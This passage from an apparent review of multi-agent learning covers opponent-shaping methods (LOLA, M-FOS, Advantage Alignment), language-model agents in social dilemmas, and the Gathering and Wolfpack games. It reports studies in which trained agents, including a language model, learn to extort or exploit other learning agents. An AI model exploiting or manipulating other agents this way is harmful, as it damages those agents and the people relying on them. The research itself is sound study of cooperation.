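Memory makes cooperation possible but does not lead these agents to it. Suppose the other agent's probability of cooperating is higher by r after a cooperative move than after a defection. Cooperating then lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff by 2r in the next round, so without discounting it is worthwhile only if r is greater than 1/2. Agents that start with random policies are seldom that responsive, and their gradients do not push them to become so. An agent that rewards cooperation lowers its own payoff by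 1 each time, and it recovers that loss only if the other agent learns to cooperate more, which the gradient does not take into account.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that remember one round. Each policy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, the agents learned to defect after every outcome and earned −1.98 per round on average. Noisy gradient estimates don't explain this, because the researchers calculated the gradients exactly. Impatience doesn't explain it either, because the discount factor was 0.96 and grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs at 1/2 or above.

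Gradient learners can stop cooperating even when they start out reciprocating. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents that play a single round but can predict each other's move and respond to the prediction, which lets them reciprocate without a history. When two policy-gradient learners began with strongly reciprocal policies, their cooperation started to decay after a few hundred learning steps. Against a partner that reciprocates almost perfectly, unconditional cooperation does slightly better than reciprocity because it never triggers retaliation. The agents therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which makes defection profitable again.

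### The LOLA rule

Foerster and colleagues proposed a rule called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. They call an agent that simply follows its own gradient a naive learner. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it would get after the other agent's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, it maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

The rule assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

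V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂).

Agent 1 can influence the size of agent 2's step, ∂V₂/∂θ₂, through its own parameters. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which it should move:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The term ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the naive gradient. The rest is the shaping term. In it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and the mixed derivative measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters what agent 2 learns. Their product rewards agent 1 for making agent 2 learn something useful to agent 1. (Full differentiation produces one more term, because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues leave it out to concentrate on shaping.)

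If neither agent reacts to the past, agent 2 loses 1 by cooperating whatever p is, so the mixed derivative is zero. Agent 1 therefore cannot influence what agent 2 learns, and LOLA agents also defect.

The result changes when agent 1 can reciprocate. Suppose it cooperates with probability a after a defection and a + r after a cooperative move, while agent 2 cooperates at a constant rate q. Agent 1 then cooperates at an overall rate of a + rq, and without discounting the payoffs become

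V₁ = −2 − a + (2 − r)q

V₂ = −2 + 2a + (2r − 1)q.

A naive learner in agent 1's place would reduce both a and r, since the slopes are −1 and −q. For LOLA, the mixed derivative is 0 for a and 2 for r. The slope for a stays at −1, but the slope for r becomes −q + 2η(2 − r). If q = 1/2 and r = 0, this slope is 4η − 1/2, which is positive when η is above 1/8. Agent 1 then raises r, making its cooperation more conditional on agent 2's. Once r passes 1/2, agent 2 gains by cooperating and learns to do so. Meanwhile, agent 1 stops cooperating after defections and ends up playing tit-for-tat, with a = 0 and r = 1.

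### Results with LOLA

In Foerster and colleagues' 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get if both always cooperated. They played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for naive learners. When the LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from play, they averaged −1.17 per round.

A separate comparison shows what each kind of learner earned against each kind of opponent:

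| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner earns** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent earns** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule the other agent uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than ordinary LOLA did, so they saw no sign of an arms race towards higher orders.

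LOLA then played in a round-robin tournament with four older learning algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the Prisoner's Dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a purely competitive game.

The Coin Game tested LOLA with neural networks. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Two agents that pick up every coin they can reach score zero on average. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

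### What the rule needs to know

These LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, which rival developers would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues therefore had each agent estimate the other's policy from its actions. Agents then cooperated less in the Coin Game, and the share of coins they collected in their own colour fell to about 60%.

Besides the problem of noisy estimates, LOLA can make different updates for sets of weights that produce exactly the same behaviour, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An agent that sees only its partner's actions cannot tell which set its partner has. LOLA agents with neural-network policies often defected even in the one-step-memory game where agents using simple tables of probabilities had reached tit-for-tat. Their alternative, POLA, limits how far each update changes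 the agent's behaviour instead of its weights. POLA agents cooperated much more reliably, including when they had to infer each other's policies, but the method usually needs many simulated games for each update.

LOLA's results also depend on η, the learning rate it assumes for the other agent. Hutter kept the actual learning rate at 1 and varied η from 0.1 to 100 in the single-round game with predictions. At low values, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when η was about 3. At much higher values it was less reliable but still the most common outcome. Raising one agent's η from 1 to 3 gave it no advantage over the other.

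In a game of Chicken that paid 40 for driving straight against a driver who swerves and 30 for mutual swerving, an agent with η = 3 averaged 33 against an agent with η = 1, which averaged about 10. A designer would therefore have a reason to adjust η to beat rivals.

### When both agents shape

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Hutter analyses a game in which two agents choose numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each agent is rewarded for making its own number high, but both lose if the sum is too large. Naive learners settle at a sum of 1, for a combined payoff of 0. LOLA agents with η = 0.1 each raise their number because they expect the other to lower its own. They settle at a sum of about 1.31, for a combined payoff of −0.82.

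A modified rule called stable opponent shaping (SOS) avoids this loss, but a LOLA agent can exploit an SOS agent. Hutter notes that two developers choosing between the rules would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would do better if both chose SOS, yet each gains by choosing LOLA.

Researchers had suspected that the false assumption caused these failures. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *COLA* by training neural networks to produce updates in which each agent correctly anticipates the other's shaping. The resulting agents converged under a wider range of assumed learning rates and earned nearly the highest possible total in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did not learn tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that even mutually consistent updates can move agents away from stable solutions of the underlying game, so correcting the assumption does not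 remove the problem.

The most extreme failure occurred in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) set the cost of a crash at 100 for each driver. A LOLA agent soon learned to drive straight to make the other driver swerve, which worked against most learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, both drove straight and averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about zero.

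### Exploiting an agent that learns

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS, which plans across a hundred learning steps. It treats each episode of the repeated game as a single move in a larger game. The M-FOS agent chooses a policy before each episode, and the other agent learns from what happened afterwards. The M-FOS agent is rewarded for its total over all the episodes, so it can accept early losses to influence what the other agent learns. It discovers how to do this by trial and error and does not need to know the other agent's learning rule.

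Against a naive learner, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round and left its opponent with −2.14. The opponent would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often enough. It then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion, so the learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had already changed.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in this game can extort its opponent by using a fixed strategy that ties their scores together. The opponent earns more by cooperating more, but the extorter gains even more. M-FOS learned an extortion strategy when it faced an agent that always switched to its best response.

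M-FOS could also exploit LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, although second-order LOLA had failed to do so. That result depended on training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies. When M-FOS was trained with a policy-gradient method, the two agents earned almost the same.

Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Two M-FOS agents trained this way cooperated and earned −1.01 each. The ability to shape another agent's learning therefore led to cooperation when both agents had it and to exploitation when only one did.

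### Simpler shaping rules

Later methods avoid calculating the other agent's learning step. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, which depend on how the first agent responds. If the first agent defects more often after a defection, it lowers the value of defecting for the other agent, which should then defect less. LOQA agents learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, training took two hours on one processor, compared with eight for POLA. LOQA agents also met a strict standard of cooperating with each other and resisting a constant defector in every run on grids up to 6 × 6, whereas POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than 3 × 3. The method cannot shape agents that do not choose actions based on Q-values.

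Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a change in one number. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages at the current step, Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

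A₁ + βγ × (agent 1's discounted sum of past advantages) × A₂.

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and that βγ = 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the adjusted advantage of cooperating is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent learns to cooperate more. If they add up to −1, the adjusted advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, and the agent learns to cooperate less. The agent thus learns to help its partner when their past interaction has gone well for the agent, and to hurt its partner when that interaction has gone badly.

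Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA contain terms of the same form, and that the extra term is zero when the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the rule does not push agents to leave it.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how to extend the method to larger groups by adding one such term for every other agent. Duque and colleagues tested the method in a game where seven agents harvest apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. The test groups included two agents trained to exploit the others.

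### Shaping in language models

Language models can learn to defect even though they begin with habits learned from human text, which might have protected them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, and two games about dividing items, with or without a conversation first. The models started out fairly cooperative, but average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort.

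Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment, using earlier versions of the same agent as some of the partners. These models earned more together and stopped cooperating with greedy players. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such a model did not learn to exploit it. Training requires information about the other agent's rewards, which competing companies may not want to share, but the finished model does not need it.

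A language model can also shape another one for its own benefit. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS into a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and they met in five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

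| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive model learned to keep cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. Garcia Segura and colleagues found similar results when the opponent started out less cooperative. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from having more information.

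The shaper helped its opponent only when this also increased its own reward, as in the Stag Hunt. In the last row, the researchers had changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The players could choose only between two fixed moves, so the results don't show whether a model could shape another through conversation. They also don't show whether larger models would be easier or harder to exploit.

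### Cooperation through inference during play

Agents may be able to learn to cooperate without explicit shaping rules. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that read the whole history of play before each move in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other, even when each learned independently with a standard policy-gradient method.

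Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. One removed the fixed strategies, so the agents met only other learners. The other told each agent at the start who its partner was. With either change, agents no longer needed to work out their partner's strategy during play.

Weis and colleagues explain the result through extortion, and they tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within an episode, without any change to its weights.
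2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in ways that made it adapt towards cooperation.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during play, and the updates to their weights then reinforced the change.

An agent that can adapt during play can be extorted, and when two such agents play, the pressure they put on each other leads them to cooperate. Training against varied partners preserves the ability to adapt, because an agent that always defected would do badly against fixed strategies that reward cooperation.

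The choice of training partners therefore matters as much as the learning rule. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. But their evidence comes from small networks in a single game, and the language models that Piche and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy despite having these traits.

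## Conflict over scarce resources in the Gathering and Wolfpack games

A matrix game reduces cooperation to a single move, whereas real dilemmas call for whole policies that play out over time. Two fishing crews that want to protect a lake, for example, must work out how much to catch, week after week, often without seeing what the other crew takes. Leibo and colleagues list three further features of real dilemmas that a matrix game leaves out:

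- A policy can be more or less cooperative.
- Players decide at only roughly the same time, so each may see what the other is starting to do.
- Players have partial information about the world and about each other.

A learning agent has to discover how to cooperate or defect while it is still discovering which brings more reward. Leibo and colleagues built two games to study this, and found that how difficult each behaviour was affected what their agents learned.

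### From a long game to four payoffs

The formal model is a Markov game, which has a set of states. In each state, every player observes some part of the situation and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's immediate reward and the odds of each possible next state. If two players follow policies π₁ and π₂ from state s onwards, player 1's long-term payoff is

V₁(s; π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

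where rₜ is player 1's reward t steps later, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over chance events. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that both players see in full.

Now take one cooperative policy, πC, and one defecting policy, πD. They give the four familiar payoffs:

- R = V₁(s; πC, πC)
- S = V₁(s; πC, πD)
- T = V₁(s; πD, πC)
- P = V₁(s; πD, πD)

A sequential social dilemma is a triple (M, ΠC, ΠD). M is a Markov game, and ΠC and ΠD are non-overlapping sets of cooperative and defecting policies. In at least one state, the payoffs from these policies must meet the four conditions for a matrix-game dilemma.

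The researcher sorts policies into cooperative and defecting sets by choosing a measure of behaviour, α, and two cut-offs, α_c and α_d, because the rules of the game do not define these sets. If α measures aggression, a policy π is cooperative when α(π) < α_c, defecting when α(π) > α_d, and in neither set when α(π) falls in between. Whether a game counts as a dilemma therefore depends partly on what the researcher chooses to measure.

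### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents move around a small grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point, and a new one appears in its place after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but hits do not directly change either agent's score.

Each agent receives a coloured image of the grid, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. It chooses among them using its own deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

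Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long a removed player stayed away. They then divided the number of times the trained agents fired by the time both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. These differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

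In Gathering, an agent that removes a rival loses time it could have spent collecting apples, but it then has the apples to itself until the rival returns. Removing a rival is more worthwhile the longer it stays away. If apples regrow faster than one agent can collect them, the agent gains nothing from being alone.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within the capture radius, a diamond-shaped area around the prey, receives a reward. The reward is r_lone if only one wolf is in the area and r_team for each wolf if both are. The bonus for capturing together is based on the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one can.

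In Wolfpack, cooperation means hunting together, which Leibo and colleagues measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose with the team bonus and with the capture radius. Part of the radius effect may arise because more wolves can count as present within a wider radius, even if they move no differently. The bonus does not directly change the count, so its effect is clearer evidence that the wolves changed their behaviour.

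The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In some cases they met first and then moved on the prey together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited nearby until its partner arrived. Both would count as "C" in a matrix game, although they require different skills.

### Building a payoff matrix from play

Agents in Gathering never choose between two buttons marked C and D, so someone who wants to know whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma has to estimate its payoffs. Leibo and colleagues did this by treating the choice of a whole trained policy as a single move. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which they built as follows:

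1. Train some agents with plentiful apples and short removals, and others with scarce apples and long removals. The first group supplies the cooperative policies and the second the defecting ones.
2. Choose the setting to analyse, meaning one combination of apple return time and removal time.
3. Draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for player 1, and another such pair for player 2.
4. Match the policies against each other in that setting, and enter each episode's rewards in the corresponding cell of a two-by-two table.
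5. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.
6. Check the averages against the four conditions, and calculate greed (T − R) and fear (P − S).

Suppose the averages came out as below. The numbers are invented and stand for apples per episode.

| | Peaceful policy | Aggressive policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful policy** | 100, 100 | 20, 130 |
| **Aggressive policy** | 130, 20 | 60, 60 |

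Here R = 100, S = 20, T = 130 and P = 60. Mutual peace beats mutual aggression (100 > 60), being the only peaceful player (100 > 20), and taking turns at exploitation (200 > 150 over two rounds). Greed (T − R = 30) and fear (P − S = 40) are both positive, so this setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the apples return much faster, the payoffs might instead be R = 300, T = 290, S = 200 and P = 190. An aggressive player wastes steps on aiming and gains nothing from being alone. Greed and fear are both −10, so there is no reason to defect and no dilemma. The faster return of apples changes the payoff matrix even though the policies are the same.

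In the Gathering experiments, most of the settings that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear came from the risk of being peaceful against an aggressive player. Two aggressive players tended to remove each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had that time, so its payoff (S) was lower than that of a player in an aggressive pair (P).

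Wolfpack produced all three classic games, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the bonus and the radius. The cooperative policies came from training with a large bonus and radius, and the defecting policies from training with small ones. Fear is natural in this game because a wolf that waits for a partner who never comes loses time. Leibo and colleagues don't explain the greed, but it may arise because a wolf that attacks at once can still collect the team reward when its partner makes the effort to stay close.

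The first step of the procedure has a weakness, because agents from different training environments may differ in more than their willingness to cooperate. For example, an agent that trained with scarce apples has also learned where to wait for them, and any advantage from this appears in the matrix as a benefit of defection.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues next kept the rules fixed and changed the agents. The table shows how this affected defection, which means firing the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

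| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

The discount factor has the opposite effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patient players have more to lose from a partner's retaliation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that defection in Gathering works like an investment, because an agent spends time aiming now and collects extra apples later. In a hypothetical case, an agent gives up one apple now to remove a rival and gains two extra apples 30 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later apples are worth 2 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 1.5 apples today, so the attack is worthwhile. At 0.95, they are worth about 0.4, so it is not. When apples were very abundant, even the patient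 agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues do not offer a similar explanation for Wolfpack.

Later studies with other games have found that more patient agents cooperate more. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learners whose rewards depended partly on reputation cooperated much more when their discount factor was higher. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had language-model agents gossip about each other while playing a game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. Most of the models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.99.

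These results are compatible with the 2017 ones. When agents have reputations, defectors are punished later, and a patient agent gives that punishment more weight. Gathering agents choose their actions using only the current image, so they cannot remember who fired first unless the evidence is still in view. An attack therefore has a delayed benefit and little delayed punishment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues more generally that a reported cooperation rate applies to a particular combination of learning algorithm, memory and discount factor. The 2017 finding about patience should therefore not be generalised to agents that keep records of each other's conduct.

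Leibo and colleagues compared agents that stored their last 100,000 steps of experience with agents that stored their last million. They think the larger store helped Gathering agents learn to dodge the beam, a skill that benefits more from extra experience than aiming does. In Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

Agents with larger networks are more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because a larger network makes the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, attacking is harder than picking apples peacefully. An attacker must track a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice, while a peaceful agent can largely ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than chasing the prey alone because it requires attention to the partner. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues,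 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work for general readers, reports that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity.

The same change to the agents had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games, even though both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. This is the strongest evidence in the study that payoffs alone cannot predict whether learners cooperate.

### Beam use and aggression

The agents in Gathering get no reward for hurting anyone, and they fire because it gets them more apples. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, one example of the press coverage, suggests an emotional reaction to pressure. The technology writer Loukides (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that we learn nothing from the experiment, since people who don't want agents to shoot should not give them guns.

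Loukides is right that the designers put the beam there, but the experiment measured how agents' use of it changed with the supply of apples and how long a hit removed a player from the game. It therefore showed more than that agents use the tools they have, which alone would have been uninformative. The results are useful to designers who cannot remove every harmful action from a system, for instance because an action also has a legitimate use.

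A harder problem is that the rate of firing is only a proxy for defection. Several things can raise or lower it without any change in an agent's willingness to attack:

- With 10% random moves spread over eight actions, an agent that never decided to fire would still do so on about one step in eighty.
- A shot costs an agent one step. When apples are scarce and there is little else to do, that step is worth less, so some of the extra firing may be idle.
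- The count includes shots that miss.

The effect of removal time is harder to explain as idle firing, because a longer absence makes a successful attack more valuable but doesn't reduce what an agent loses by firing a stray shot. The effect of patience also fits the idea that agents fire to get apples later. On balance, there is good evidence that agents in Gathering fire strategically, although the exact rates mean little.

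In other games, tagging can help the group. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a harvesting game in which apples regrow only if players leave other apples nearby. Tagging a player there can ease the dilemma because it leaves fewer players to strip the trees. The way a game is programmed can also affect what agents learn. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) reports a version of Gathering in which both agents could remove each other in the same step. Some pairs learned to keep each other frozen, so neither collected anything, until the researchers changed the rule.

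Joint hunting has a similar problem as a measure of cooperation. One reviewer of *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* noticed that sharing the reward improved the hunt with two predators but made no difference with three. The reviewer doubted that "cooperation" was the right word for predators that converge on the same prey without sharing anything. Wolfpack partly avoids this objection because a nearby partner also receives a reward, but two wolves that each run straight at the prey may still arrive together by accident.

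### Revisions to the definition

The original definition covers two players with the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to agents with unequal abilities or rewards by giving each player its own R, S, T and P. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) adds the requirement that the total reward of all agents must rise whenever an agent switches from defection to cooperation.

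For larger groups, let R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when ℓ agents cooperate. An agent with ℓ cooperating partners gets R_c(ℓ + 1) if it cooperates and R_d(ℓ) if it defects. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) recommend plotting these two payoffs against ℓ, which gives a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting wherever the defection curve is higher. The game involves fear if this happens when few others cooperate, and greed if it happens when many do. With two players, the diagram contains just the four original payoffs.

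In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew such diagrams for nine games but obtained the policies differently. They trained defectors on individual rewards and cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group. Both kinds trained in the same environment, which avoids the main weakness of the 2017 procedure, although the two may still differ in skill.

One of the nine games, Coop Mining, resembles Wolfpack. An agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, while gold is worth more but requires several agents. The diagram mainly shows greed, because cooperators concentrate on gold and leave more iron for a defector to collect. Agents with individual rewards scored 446 on average, compared with 726 for agents with a shared reward. Independent learners therefore still fall short in a game where cooperation requires coordination, even with a newer learning algorithm than Leibo and colleagues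 used.

### Tests of the learning-difficulty explanation

The closest later use of the 2017 method is *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024). Its Stag Hunt has two agents, one stag and two plants on a five-by-five grid. Agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1 point, and a plant is worth 2 points. Each episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

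Yasir and colleagues made eight versions of a stag-hunting game, in which the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movements were either predictable or random. When its movements were predictable, the stag walked towards the nearest agent. The agents were independent policy-gradient learners. In all four versions with a predictably moving stag, they learned to hunt together much of the time. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled for plants, and their combined reward rarely exceeded 4 out of a possible 50. Longer training and a search for better settings did not help.

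The agents could hunt in those three versions. Yasir and colleagues first trained them without any reward for plants, then restored it, and the agents kept hunting. This training also produced the two sets of policies for an empirical payoff matrix. The table shows the payoffs, rounded to one decimal place, for the version with fixed starting positions and a randomly moving stag.

| | Hunter | Forager |
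|---|---|---|
| **Hunter** | 15.3, 15.3 | 0.5, 1.9 |
| **Forager** | 2.0, 0.2 | 2.0, 2.0 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which agents have very little reason for fear. With these payoffs, an agent should hunt if its partner is more than about 10% likely to hunt. Mutual hunting is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium by the usual test, because an agent should hunt if it thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage. Yasir and colleagues, however, describe mutual foraging as "risk-dominant".

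In a control experiment, they trained a single program to control both agents and maximise the combined reward, which removes the dilemma. It still settled on plants in the same three versions, so the obstacle was mostly the difficulty of discovering a joint hunt. Agents that move almost at random rarely reach a wandering stag at the same moment, but they come across plants all the time. This supports the explanation that Leibo and colleagues gave for Wolfpack. It also shows that agents can score low in a social dilemma for reasons other than conflicting interests.

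Work on Gathering qualifies the claim that cooperation is the easy option in that game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program that controlled each of ten agents, then revise it after seeing the results. The map had about 120 places for apples, each refilling after 25 steps, so the group could collect at most about 4.8 apples per step.

| How the agents chose actions | Apples collected per step by the whole group |
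|---|---|
| Q-learning with one shared table | 0.77 |
| Simple hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires | 1.29 |
| Best programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.59 |

Agents can easily learn to leave a rival alone, but learning to divide up the apples well is harder. The hand-written program is peaceful and still collects little more than a quarter of the apples. One of the successful language-model programs never fired and gave each agent the part of the map that it could reach first. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that the most efficient cooperation might require some coordination to keep two agents from heading for the same apple, and ten agents need a lot of it.

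When the language models received only the average reward as feedback, some of their code included combat routines that chased wounded opponents. When they also received measures such as equality and peace, they wrote the program that divided the territory. However, the combat code made little difference to the average harvest. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with only the average reward as feedback and 4.59 with the additional measures.

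All ten agents ran the same program, so its author had nothing to gain from letting one agent rob another. Their cooperation therefore does not show that language models have solved the dilemma in Gathering. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) acknowledges this about a later version with four agents, and describes the cooperation as the result of joint optimisation. It is not an equilibrium among agents with separate interests, which is what Leibo and colleagues were studying.

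*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses a version of Wolfpack to study how an agent adapts to unfamiliar teammates. In this version, every hunter next to a captured prey receives two points for each hunter present, so three hunters get 6 points each. Because the bonus is fixed and generous, the main question is whether the hunters can coordinate.

The network-size result has had less scrutiny than the rest. Yasir and colleagues did not vary the size of their networks, and Gallego's agents ran written code rather than neural networks. The original study compared two sizes of very small network, so its results can't be used to predict how large models will behave. Its reasoning still applies, though. Greater ability should help with whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which may be attacking or hunting together. Recent evidence from much more capable agents is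 similarly mixed. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams that shared an orchard. Claude's teams kept the orchard productive for much longer than the others, but every team eventually ate the last apple.

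## How groups of learning agents deplete a shared resource

Apples in Gathering regrow a fixed number of steps after an agent picks them, so agents can fight over the supply but cannot destroy it. In a fishery or a forest, however, how much regrows depends on how much the users leave. Groups of learning agents that share such a resource often exhaust it, even when a single agent with the same learning algorithm would conserve it.

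### Why over-harvesting pays

Suppose a harvested unit is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but leaving it in place would have produced 5 more units later. A lone agent that takes it gains 1 and loses all 5, so it should wait. If twelve agents share the stock equally, the one that takes the unit still gains 1 but loses only 5/12, or about 0.42, and the other eleven bear the rest of the loss. Each agent therefore does better by taking the unit, even though the group has a net loss of 4 each time one does.

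More generally, if a unit left unharvested would produce k later units for N agents to share equally, harvesting it benefits the individual when k is less than N and hurts the group when k is more than 1. The dilemma arises when k is between 1 and N, a range that widens with each additional agent. Economists describe this as a gap between an agent's gain and its share of the marginal cost, the cost of harvesting one more unit.

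Discounting strengthens the temptation to harvest now. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 5 units that arrive 100 steps later are worth about 1.8 now. A lone agent would still wait for them, but one of twelve agents would count only its own share of the loss, about 0.15. The calculation also assumes that a unit stays in place if the agent leaves it. If a rival takes the unit a moment later, the agent's restraint does nothing to preserve the resource.

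### The Commons Game

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game to find out what learning agents do under these incentives. As in Gathering, agents move around a grid and earn 1 point per apple. But the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it, as Perolat and colleagues set out in their appendix:

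| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
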